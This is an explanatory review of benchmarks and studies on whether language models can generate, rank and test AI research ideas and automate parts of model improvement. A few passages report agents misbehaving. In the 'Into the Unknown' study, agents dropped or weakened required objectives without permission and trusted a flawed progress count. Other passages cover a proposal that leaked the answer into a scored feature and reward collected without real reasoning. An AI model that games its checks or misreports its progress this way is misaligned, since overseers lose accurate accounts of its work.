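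The table gives the stricter results for four of the five models.

| Model | Bits needed to reach half of the papers | Bits needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 104.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 141.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 111.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 | Not reached |

The first three models are effectively tied at the halfway mark. Opus 5 scored 72.4 and 77.5 bits in two identical runs on 40 practice papers, so a gap of one or two bits isn't meaningful. The models differ more on the harder papers. GLM 5.3, the only open-weight model in the group, is well behind on the stricter standard, though Wen and colleagues describe it as competitive with Astra on the looser one.

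Combining Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra lowered the median to 55.8 bits. The combined system picks one of the three at random, so its chance of success is the average of theirs. On any paper, it needs at most 1.58 bits more than the best of the three. The median fell by 14.1 bits because different models did well on different papers. This drop raises the guaranteed chance of success by a factor of about 18,000. Extra attempts by a single model would also produce some of this gain. But on the practice papers, combining two runs of Opus 5 gave a result only about 2 bits lower than the better run, so the differences between models probably matter more than the extra attempts.

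Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On the practice papers, with the looser standard, Opus 5 needed a median of 45.0 bits at high effort and 54.6 at maximum, although at maximum it reached all 40 papers instead of 39. Fable 5.1 needed 48.9 bits at high effort and 46.6 at maximum, but its two runs also used different guides. Thinking longer in a single line of thought doesn't seem to be a reliable way to reach other people's ideas, which fits Chen, Zhao and Cohan's finding that thinking mode made two models' ideas narrower.

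Post-training made a much bigger difference. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a pretrained base model, but the median result on the practice papers improved from 100.6 bits with GLM 5.2 to 53.4 with GLM 5.3 (lower is better). Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so this suggests that GLM 5.2 already had much of the knowledge it needed but used it badly. This is only one pair of models, and part of the gain may come from GLM 5.3 being better at the game itself, for example at setting sensible probabilities, rather than at having ideas.

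Wen and colleagues also broke down how Opus 5 used its bits. The 74 runs that met the stricter standard used an average of 72.2 bits, including 11.6 to find the field and 3.5 to find the kind of contribution. Searching for missing concepts used 43.7 bits, nearly half of them in searches that needed the letter hints. Opus 5 could therefore get to the right area with fairly few bits, but the dozens of phrases it offered often did not include the paper's central concept.

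The hardest targets were technical reports, in which a team describes how it built a model. None of the five models arrived at even the direction of the report on Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. Two other technical reports were among the three papers that were most expensive for the combined system to reach. This is discouraging because technical reports are the papers closest to the work of improving leading models. But Wen and colleagues attribute the Kimi K3 failure to the number of new techniques the report combines, and a test with one target idea per paper is poorly suited to such a report.

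### What such small probabilities mean

At 69.9 bits, the guaranteed chance is only about one in a billion trillion, but a model doesn't necessarily need that many attempts to have a good idea.

The figure is a lower bound on the chance of reaching the idea, because it counts only the route that the guide took. The same idea may be reachable through a huge number of other questions and answers, and nobody knows how much higher the true chance is.

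The figure also measures the chance of reaching one particular idea, and any specific piece of good work is improbable. Wen and colleagues measured how many bits GLM 5.3 needs to reproduce the summaries of the target papers word for word. The median was 1,147 bits, which corresponds to a 1 in 2^1,147 chance of writing that exact text. GLM 5.3 can still write a good summary, because many different texts would be good summaries. If there are also many good research ideas that nobody has published, a model could regularly find some of them and still almost never find the one that topped a list on a given day in June. Human researchers might do no better at finding that one idea, but Wen and colleagues give no human score, so we can't tell whether 70 bits is a lot.

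A good score on the test wouldn't prove much about a model's usefulness either. The test rewards a model for giving the right idea some probability among many others, but it doesn't measure whether the model could tell which of those ideas would work. Wen and colleagues list this among the test's limitations.

The absolute numbers also depend on the experimental setup, not only on the model's ability to come up with ideas. The setup included a map of topics, which GPT-5.6 Sol drew up. Wen and colleagues found that their ready-made question strategies improved every model's baseline performance, and a better set of questions would presumably improve the results further. When Astra could submit eight candidate ideas at once instead of one, the median number of bits it needed under the looser standard fell from 63.7 to 53.1, a far larger change than the differences between the three leading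 models. The choice of guide seems to matter less, since replacing Fable 5 with Opus 5 as the guide changed the median for Opus 5 by only 0.1 bits.

The results depend heavily on the judge. Going from the looser to the stricter standard raises the median for Opus 5 from 47.5 to 70.4 bits, which cuts the guaranteed chance by a factor of about eight million. Whether a proposal contains "the same idea" or only "a related idea" is a matter of opinion, and here a language model decided, using a summary by another language model. A vague enough proposal might pass without containing the idea. Wen and colleagues saw some vague wording in the proposals but no more serious attempts to trick the judge. Comparisons between models under the same rules are therefore more trustworthy than any single number of bits.

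### An unpublished project as the target

The best way to guard against memorisation is to test a model on an idea that nobody has published. Anthropic reports such a test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. An early version of the model worked on an unpublished machine learning task and "rediscovered 4 of 5 key insights". The older Claude Opus 4.6 found two.

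It isn't clear who ran the test. Anthropic names METR and Epoch AI as outside testers of the model, but it describes this result separately, under the work of unnamed "additional external partners". Anthropic also doesn't describe the task, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles the work of improving a leading model.

The people who wrote the task considered some of the model's findings to be real insights that require an understanding of algorithms. They had no direct human comparison, but from trials on a simpler version they estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, test and implement the model's insights. Anthropic attributes the missed insight to the model's limited time, which restricted how many experiments it could run, and to weaknesses in its research, including poor judgement of its own ideas.

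This is a more realistic test than guessing the subject of a paper, because the model could run experiments. But the result is also harder to interpret, since a model that can easily check each guess doesn't need to be good at guessing. The model learned something about the answer from every experiment, much as a model does from a guide's reply in Priced Guidance, but here nobody measured how much help it got this way. Anthropic notes that the task may be especially suitable for AI because it was well defined, with a clear signal of success and fairly quick feedback.

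Five insights from one task are also too few to measure how much better one model is than another. If both models were equally good and the insights were independent, a gap of two or more in Mythos Preview's favour would be quite common by chance. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, doesn't report the test again, so it can't show whether the score has risen since.

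## Judging which proposals are worth running

A model can write proposals far faster than anyone can test them. In the Stanford studies, a model wrote thousands of ideas, while testing one took a researcher about 100 hours. Experiments also use scarce computing time, so a company that chooses better experiments gets more improvements from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines taste in experiments by this efficiency, so someone who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the expert's taste.

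One test of this judgement is whether a model picks the idea that scores higher on a benchmark when someone runs both. Another is whether it picks the idea that experienced researchers would choose. Benchmark results are the better standard where they exist, since experts' ratings of untried ideas barely predicted how those ideas turned out. But many research questions have no score that could settle them.

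### Predicting which published idea won

Machine learning papers typically include a table comparing a new method with older ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used these tables to build a test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They had a model extract the methods and scores, and describe each method without its results. They then paired methods from the same paper, because comparisons across papers can reflect differences in setup. The winner of each pair was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks.

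Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, which left 1,585. The 6,000 training pairs were unchecked. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of GPT-4.1, the main model, ended.

GPT-4.1 picked the winner about 52% of the time, even when it could search for and read earlier papers. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did about the same. After further training on the 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner 77.0% of the time. It improved only when the team trained it to give the answer directly. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy was 48%.

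The team also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave them 45 of the pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs and the tuned system for 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs, which luck could explain. But the experts seem to have been close to guessing. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, and five people flipping coins would do so 69% of the time.

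Authors rarely publish a table in which their own method loses, so the system might have learned to spot the new method. Wen, Si and colleagues checked this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% on pairs where it didn't. The system seems to rely somewhat on such features, but they can't explain most of its success.

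A harder test used 33 unpublished ideas from the Stanford execution study. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline and was right 63.6% of the time. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to new proposals.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. Its 11,488 pairs came from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning, and the best untuned small model scored 30%.

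A score of 30% on a choice between two options is slightly better than random guessing under the strict scoring rule used here. Language models often pick whichever option comes first, so Mule and colleagues showed each pair twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if the model picked the winner both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero. A model that consistently picks on a basis unrelated to quality, such as the length of the description, would score about 50%.

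Wen, Si and colleagues used the same rule, which makes their result for untuned models harder to interpret. They describe 52% as no better than random guessing, but a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. Some of GPT-4.1's errors may be pairs on which it contradicted itself, and it might have shown some skill if it had been forced to choose. The experts judged each pair only once, so they were held to a looser standard than the models.

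The small model's lead over GPT-5 also depends on the test ideas resembling its training ideas. Both sets came from the same years and the same kinds of leaderboard. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, all involving results reported in 2024 or later, the tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On the pairs that Wen, Si and colleagues collected, the best version of the small model scored 67.5%.

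Some versions of the small model gave explanations, but these were unreliable. One version stopped reasoning during training and still received the reward for formatting its answer correctly. Another tended to give shallow reasons, such as calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

### Forecasting new experiments

Published results make convenient test questions, but an AI company needs to forecast experiments that nobody has run. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for small machine learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares. In half the prompts, they asked for a change that would improve the score, and in the other half, for a plausible change that would worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from each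 program, its original score and the proposed code change.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, with an R² of 0.49. R² measures how closely predictions track results, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect straight line. Bansal and colleagues show that, if predictions and results follow bell curves, the gain of a model's top pick over the average idea is, on average, √R² times that of the best idea. That is about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models.

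These figures may be too optimistic for real research. Mixing in ideas that were meant to fail probably makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart, whereas a real batch contains only ideas someone hoped would work. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. Each experiment ran only once, for at most 15 minutes.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But an uncertain forecaster's predictions should be less extreme than the outcomes, because it can't foresee everything that produces the extremes. Their figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of a given size, the real change averages about 80% of that size, so by this measure its predictions are slightly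 too large.

A proposal can raise the score without being a better idea, as one of Opus 5.5's most accurate forecasts shows. The task was to predict which Reddit requests for free pizza succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that recorded whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real improvement was 2.75. But the giver can be known only if somebody gave a pizza, so the column reveals the answer. A filter based on predicted scores would rank this proposal near the top.

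*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of improving language models. The team, mostly at Amazon, ran 2,653 experiments on pretraining, post-training and ways to make a finished model run faster, using about 172,000 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5 read a description of each setup and a proposed change, then predicted the gain. In some tests it also saw records of earlier experiments on the same setup.

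The team then simulated a researcher who has 16 proposals and can run only three. The table shows the average gain this researcher would lose by missing the best of the 16. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Experiments | Random choice | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with past records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
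| Teaching mathematics to a 1.7-billion-parameter model (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on code, 7-billion-parameter model (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Making a model run faster (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

Opus 5 was much better than chance at picking pretraining and post-training experiments, without fine-tuning or past records. This is a clear advance on the untuned models of 2025, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

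Past records helped more than longer reasoning. On the 100-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues scored how well the predicted ranking of proposals matched the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the score from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding past records at low effort improved it from 0.61 to 0.89. All 13 models the team tested did better with records, and the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them.

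Records from other setups also helped, but the model had to identify when they applied. One setup, nanochat, already used Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. Similar experiments on other setups had mostly gone well, so a simple statistical predictor that used them predicted that a variant of Muon would improve nanochat's score by 0.018 bits per byte. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the score would get worse by 0.035, and it got worse by 0.036.

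Better predictions had a smaller effect on the final result. In a simulation of 24 experiments over eight rounds, records from the same setup raised the best gain by 15.8% compared with Opus 5 alone. The experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so a company would still need to check whether the winning changes work at scale. But large AI companies probably have far more past experiments to give their models than Wang and colleagues had.

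### Agreeing with experienced researchers

Some proposals have no benchmark score to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge such proposals as experienced researchers do. Its proposals concern AI safety, so the results are only indirect evidence about capabilities research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system that its designers hadn't thought to test. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

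Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher had made with strong confidence. Neither discussion nor strong confidence was enough alone. Agreement was 59% for strongly confident judgements made before discussion, and 49% after discussion when judgements weren't filtered by confidence. Researchers disagreed most often because they had different expectations about the research, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.

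The final test kept only judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after the discussions, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these judgements. These are unusually clear cases, because the filters removed the pairs that researchers found close or felt unsure about.

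Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's result is only narrowly above chance. Its agreement with the researchers rose with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum.

Much of the shortfall comes from pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, despite scoring instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall 60%, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right.

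The comparison also favours the people, who talked to a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model judged alone. Even so, general ability doesn't seem to be enough to judge proposals well. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general tests of agents. The lowest-scoring model got about 41%. On so few pairs, a model with no skill can score that low by luck, but a model could also score below chance because it consistently rates proposals higher for features that researchers discount.

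Even a perfect score would only show that a model's choices match the preferences of these ten researchers. Nobody ran the proposals to find out which produced better research, and the experts in Wen, Si and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting results.

Another way to judge ideas that lack a common score is to see what other researchers did with them. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning methods for language models and ranked them by citations per month over their first 15 months. Models then tried to predict the ranking by comparing summaries of the papers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, and more detailed summaries hardly helped.

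It's hard to conclude much about research taste from this, because citation speed is a poor proxy for quality. A paper may gather citations because it comes from a famous laboratory, includes useful code or covers a fashionable subject, while a valuable method that a company keeps secret gets no citations. Mahajan and colleagues call the measure flawed. They also had no human scores for comparison, so the models may have done no worse than researchers would.

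### How much computing a filter saves

Even an unreliable filter can save a lot of compute. Suppose a model writes 100 proposals, of which 10 would be real improvements. The table shows what happens if the filter judges each proposal correctly 60% of the time, as Fable 5 did on TASTE, or 77% of the time, as the human researchers did.

| Filter | Good proposals run | Bad proposals run | Runs per success |
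|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Right 60% of the time | 6 | 36 | 7 |
| Right 77% of the time | 7.7 | 20.7 | 3.7 |

If *b* is the share of proposals that are good and *a* is the filter's accuracy, then

runs per success = 1 + ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × ((1 − *a*) / *a*)

The filters also reject some good proposals, but this matters less when proposals are easy to generate. With the better filter, a company could get ten successes by writing about 130 proposals and running 37 of them. Without a filter, it would need to run 100.

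Good proposals may be much rarer than one in ten. In the nanochat project, only about one automated experiment in 35 produced a change that transferred to larger models. At that rate, a filter that is right 77% of the time would reduce the number of runs per success from about 35 to about 11.

The example treats accuracy on pairs as if it were accuracy on yes-or-no decisions about single proposals. This favors the judge, because picking the better of two proposals is usually easier than predicting whether one will work. Suppose each pair contains one good and one bad proposal, and the judge's scores for good and bad proposals follow bell curves of equal width. Then 77% on pairs corresponds to about 70% on single proposals, and 60% corresponds to about 57%. The number of runs needed per success rises to 4.9 and 7.8, respectively.

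A company could also rank all 100 proposals and run only the top ten. Under the same assumptions, it would average 3.4 successes with the better judge and 1.7 with the weaker one, compared with 1 if it chose at random. All these estimates count every success equally, though. A judge that tends to reject unfamiliar ideas could save many runs and still lose the few proposals that matter most.

TasteVal measures the saving directly, using eight unpublished tasks meant to resemble research at leading AI companies. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent always does the programming, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, with a 95% confidence interval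 from 1.15 to 4.37.

TasteVal and TASTE set very different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with TASTE, where no model came close to the researchers. In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem, progress is scored, and the model sees the result of each experiment before designing the next. In TASTE, a model has to judge a whole research plan from its description.

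## Choosing the next step in the middle of an investigation

Someone halfway through an investigation has logs, failed runs and partial results to read, and has already spent part of the budget. After each result, they can continue, check something first, change course or stop. This differs from inventing a method, which starts with a problem and a baseline and leaves them free to propose almost anything.

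Checking the cause of a problem is easy to undervalue because it doesn't directly improve anything. Suppose a GRPO run has stalled, and the cause could be either easy questions or entropy collapse. Testing a fix, such as harder questions or more exploration, may take hours, but reading a few dozen groups of answers takes minutes. If the answers vary in wording and are all correct, the questions are probably too easy. If the answers are nearly identical, whether right or wrong, the model has probably stopped exploring.

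Models can be very good at choosing the next step when each test gives a clear answer, though the cause of a failed experiment is rarely that easy to identify. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days of work.

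### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic took the 129 moments in its next-step test from sessions between January and March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The problems were open-ended, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. At each moment, the researcher took a detour from which the session later recovered. Nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Mythos Preview, proposed a next step without seeing the detour. Another Claude model then compared each proposal with the researcher's step, judging with hindsight.

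Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic compares the models with a "practical ceiling", the score of an ideal answer written by a model that had seen the whole session. Even a very good researcher would probably score below this ceiling, because the evidence available at the time doesn't always point to the best step.

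To check whether the judge simply preferred suggestions from other Claude models, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. If the judge had that bias, the models' suggestions should have won often here too, but they won only about 20% of the time.

### Why 50% is not parity

A model that wins half of these comparisons isn't as good as the researchers. Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researcher's step had room for improvement, and it says the comparison isn't like-for-like. Some of the steps were probably sensible but unlucky. For example, a researcher might check the data for errors, a common cause of poor scores, and lose an afternoon because the data was fine. Since the selection picked out the researchers' bad luck but not the models', a model with exactly the researchers' judgement would probably win more than half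 the time.

The judging also favours the model. The judge knew what had gone wrong with the researcher's step, but nobody carried out the model's step, so any problems with it stayed hidden. In the Stanford studies, AI ideas lost their lead once researchers had tried them, and some of these suggestions might also look worse once tried. Given these advantages, Opus 4.5's 51% is not very impressive, since the judge rated about half of its suggestions no better than a step that had led the session astray.

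The two sets of moments give a rough idea of how a model would do on an ordinary mix. Let *s* be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go off course, and suppose that all other moments are like the 127 strong ones. If the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, then

win rate = 0.64 × *s* + 0.20 × (1 − *s*)

This estimate reaches 50% only when *s* is about 0.68, so Mythos Preview would lose most comparisons unless researchers went off course at more than two-thirds of their decisions. That is probably too harsh on the model, because the 127 moments favour the researcher for the same reason that the 129 favour the model, and because a model that proposes the same strong step as the researcher can't win the comparison.

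The trend across models is more informative than any single model's score. Every model faced the same moments and the same human choices, so most of these advantages apply equally to all of them. Mythos Preview won about 17 more comparisons than Opus 4.5. If the two scores came from separate sets of moments, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in thirty.

Choosing moments that went badly may favour later models over Opus 4.5. The researchers were working with Claude at the time, possibly Opus 4.5, and Claude may have suggested some of the detours. If Opus 4.5 did, the sample would be weighted towards moments when it had poor judgement. The judge may also rate steps higher when they resemble its own, which would help the models most like it. The rise from 51% to 64% is still reasonable evidence that newer models suggest better next steps, but the true improvement could be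 smaller.

A fairer test would pick moments at random, including the many routine ones. At each moment, researchers would copy the project, take the human's next step in one copy and the model's in the other, and have the same agent continue both with the same amount of computing. Someone who didn't know which was which would then judge how far each had got. About 100 moments would be enough to reliably detect a true win rate of 64%, but detecting 55% would take about 800. The test would be expensive because each moment needs two continued investigations. TasteVal, Sherburn's test of compute efficiency, does carry out the model's choices, but it scores whole attempts, so it can't show which decisions were good.

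### Learning from failed experiments

One bad step matters less if the agent learns from it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handled their own results in 800 research attempts. They built 100 tasks from published papers and told each of eight agents what scientists had known before the paper and what remained unexplained, but not what the paper found. Attempts averaged 92 steps, and each was meant to end with the agent reviewing its own report. A judging agent then read the reports, logs, code and data, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns.

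Fei and colleagues conclude that none of the agents reliably check their output against what they found, revise it when it doesn't hold up, or evaluate whether their approach was sound. The judging agent mostly agreed with human experts on a sample of 50 attempts, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels that concern adaptability, which matter most here. The tasks also span seven scientific fields, so this is indirect evidence about AI capabilities research.

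They also attribute the weakness to the models rather than the scaffolds, because it appeared in all eight agents. Their experiment can't separate the two, since each model ran in only one scaffold and six of the eight agents used the same scaffold.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that the scaffold does matter. It compares two ways for an agent to respond to a failed experiment. The simpler method is to reflect on what went wrong and try again. The other is to write several competing explanations from the evidence of the failed run, rank them, and use them to correct the experiment over several rounds. The agent recovered and produced measurable results on 5 of 12 topics with the simpler method and on 11 of 12 with the other. Twelve topics is a small test, and getting results is a lower bar than getting good ones, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Agents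 may often fail to recover because they settle on one explanation too early.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) measured learning from experience more cleanly by using *Earthborne Rangers*, a game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Players try to complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI told the models that only the last fifth of their games would count and encouraged them to take notes. Over 30 games, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's score of 20.

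Part of the problem was that the models tried too few strategies. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck, but the models it compared played 50% to 100% of their practice games with a single type.

The models also kept making the same tactical mistake with fatigue, the game's form of damage, which removes cards from the deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. An outside audit commissioned by Epoch AI found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

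Newer models do learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that by October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten games than when it had two. Other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games.

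Some of the progress in scores came from a single discovery by GPT-6 Astra, whose score rose sharply once it worked out how to use one card to bypass much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI then banned the card, although it considers the approach legitimate and its best human player had used it too. In research, a company might want exactly this kind of discovery.

These results are only indirect evidence about research. Agents can replay the game from the same starting point, and every attempt ends with a score. In research, a failed training run uses computing time and often changes what is worth trying next, and there may be no score to show whether the new direction is better.

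### When agents stop

It's hard to tell whether an agent stopped at the right time, because usually nobody sees what would have happened if it had continued. The clearest example of bad timing comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPU credits for experiments.

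Both agents came up with directions close to those in the papers, then rejected them after testing them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, about 7% of the time available, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They finished with more than half of the money unspent, although they could check their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use the rest.

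An agent that drops ideas after one failed small test will throw away many good ones. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 73%, which could be a worthwhile gain. If researchers test the old and new versions on different sets of 100 questions, the new version will score no higher than the old one about a third of the time.

The agents dropped good directions too quickly and also held on to weak ones. When automated reviewers criticised their papers, they added caveats to the findings and carried on. The original papers' authors gave the results overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, had a similar outcome, so the problem isn't specific to one model or scaffold. But two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

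*ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on tasks built from scientific software, found large differences in how long agents keep trying. A Claude Haiku model spent an average of 7.7 minutes on unsuccessful attempts and never ran out of time or money. A Qwen model spent an average of 48.5 minutes on unsuccessful attempts and exhausted its budget on 37.3% of all its attempts. Neither stopping early nor continuing longer is clearly better, and how an attempt ended doesn't show why the agent stopped.

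Starting again can be worthwhile even when an agent has learned nothing from a failed attempt. In *ScienceIDE*, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure for 28% of model-task pairs. One failure at such a task is weak evidence that the agent can't do it, so giving up after the first try would be a mistake if another try takes few resources.

Agents also stop because they wrongly believe they have finished. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts by nine agents at open scientific problems. Some agents abandoned a required objective, and others replaced it with fewer experiments or an easier comparison without permission. One agent wrote a program to check its progress, which reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The program didn't count four experiments in the agent's plan because the agent had never scheduled them. In later reviews, the agent kept trusting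 this count without checking it against the plan, and the four experiments were still missing at the end.

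## Improving a fixed score by proposing, testing and trying again

Stopping at the wrong time does less harm when each attempt takes minutes and ends with a number. Researchers can set up much of the work of improving models this way. They fix a starting program and a score, such as accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, and an agent repeats the same loop until the time or money runs out:

1. It proposes a change to the program.
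2. It writes the change into the code and runs it.
3. It reads the score, and perhaps the training logs.
4. It keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise.
5. It uses the results so far to propose another change.

When a score is quick to compute, an agent can make up for weak ideas by testing many of them. Suppose only one proposal in 100 beats the current best. An agent that can test 50 proposals has about a 40% chance of finding an improvement, and one that can test 500 has a better than 99% chance. The agent can also start each attempt from the best program so far, so improvements build on one another. If each test took a month, the agent would get only twelve attempts a year, and its choice of ideas would matter much more.

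The score also has to be reliable. If chance typically moves it by one point from run to run, the best of 500 worthless changes will look like a gain of about three points.

### Replacing the human executors with a program

Some of the Stanford researchers who had paid people to carry out AI ideas later automated that step. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, a model turns each written idea into code. It makes ten attempts in parallel and can revise each one up to twice if it doesn't fit the starting program. The system uses the first version that fits. A scheduler then finds free chips, and a worker program runs the experiment and returns the score and logs.

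The team gave this system two tasks. The post-training task was to beat GRPO at training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The score was the highest validation accuracy the model reached within a fixed training time.

The pretraining task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. During the search, every run lasted 25 minutes and the score depended on the final loss. The team timed only the winning program, on the contest's standard eight chips.

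Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each began by proposing and implementing 50 ideas per task. Most of the code ran, but the success rate depended on which model wrote it. Sonnet's post-training ideas produced a result 84% of the time when Sonnet implemented them and 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. A score of zero in this system often means that the code failed, not that the idea was bad.

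The team then ran an evolutionary search, which keeps the better ideas and builds new ones from them. It ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for post-training and 80 for pretraining. The ideas in the first round were all new. In the second, the model wrote half of its proposals by combining the strengths of ideas that had beaten the starting program. For the other half, it saw a random sample of earlier ideas and had to suggest something completely different. In later rounds, a larger share of the proposals combined successful ideas.

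| Task | Starting program | Best from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining (minutes to reach the target) | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

Both gains over the starting programs are large. The human result for post-training comes from the best student in a Stanford graduate course, who had the same limit on training time. The search's lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, especially as its result is the best of 500 ideas, scored on the same questions used to choose it.

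In pretraining, the best human program was about nine times as fast as the one the search found. The human record came from a community effort in which 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026). Ten rounds of search is a short effort by comparison. But the code for every record is public, so the models had probably seen some of the winning tricks in training, and they still didn't combine them.

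The models learned from their results. The team compared the first three rounds of GPT-5's pretraining search with the same number of ideas generated without feedback. The two were level in the first round, but the search was well ahead from the second onwards.

### Why the search levelled off

Only Opus 4.5's results kept improving as the search went on, and its best pretraining program came in the last round. Results from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

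Sonnet got its best post-training result in the third round, with a simpler rule that worked better than GRPO in this setup. GRPO normally corrects for answers written by a slightly older version of the model and caps the size of updates. Sonnet dropped both the correction and the cap, then spent the remaining rounds on variations of the simpler rule. The search design probably encouraged this, because it required more and more combinations of the ideas that had worked best in earlier rounds.

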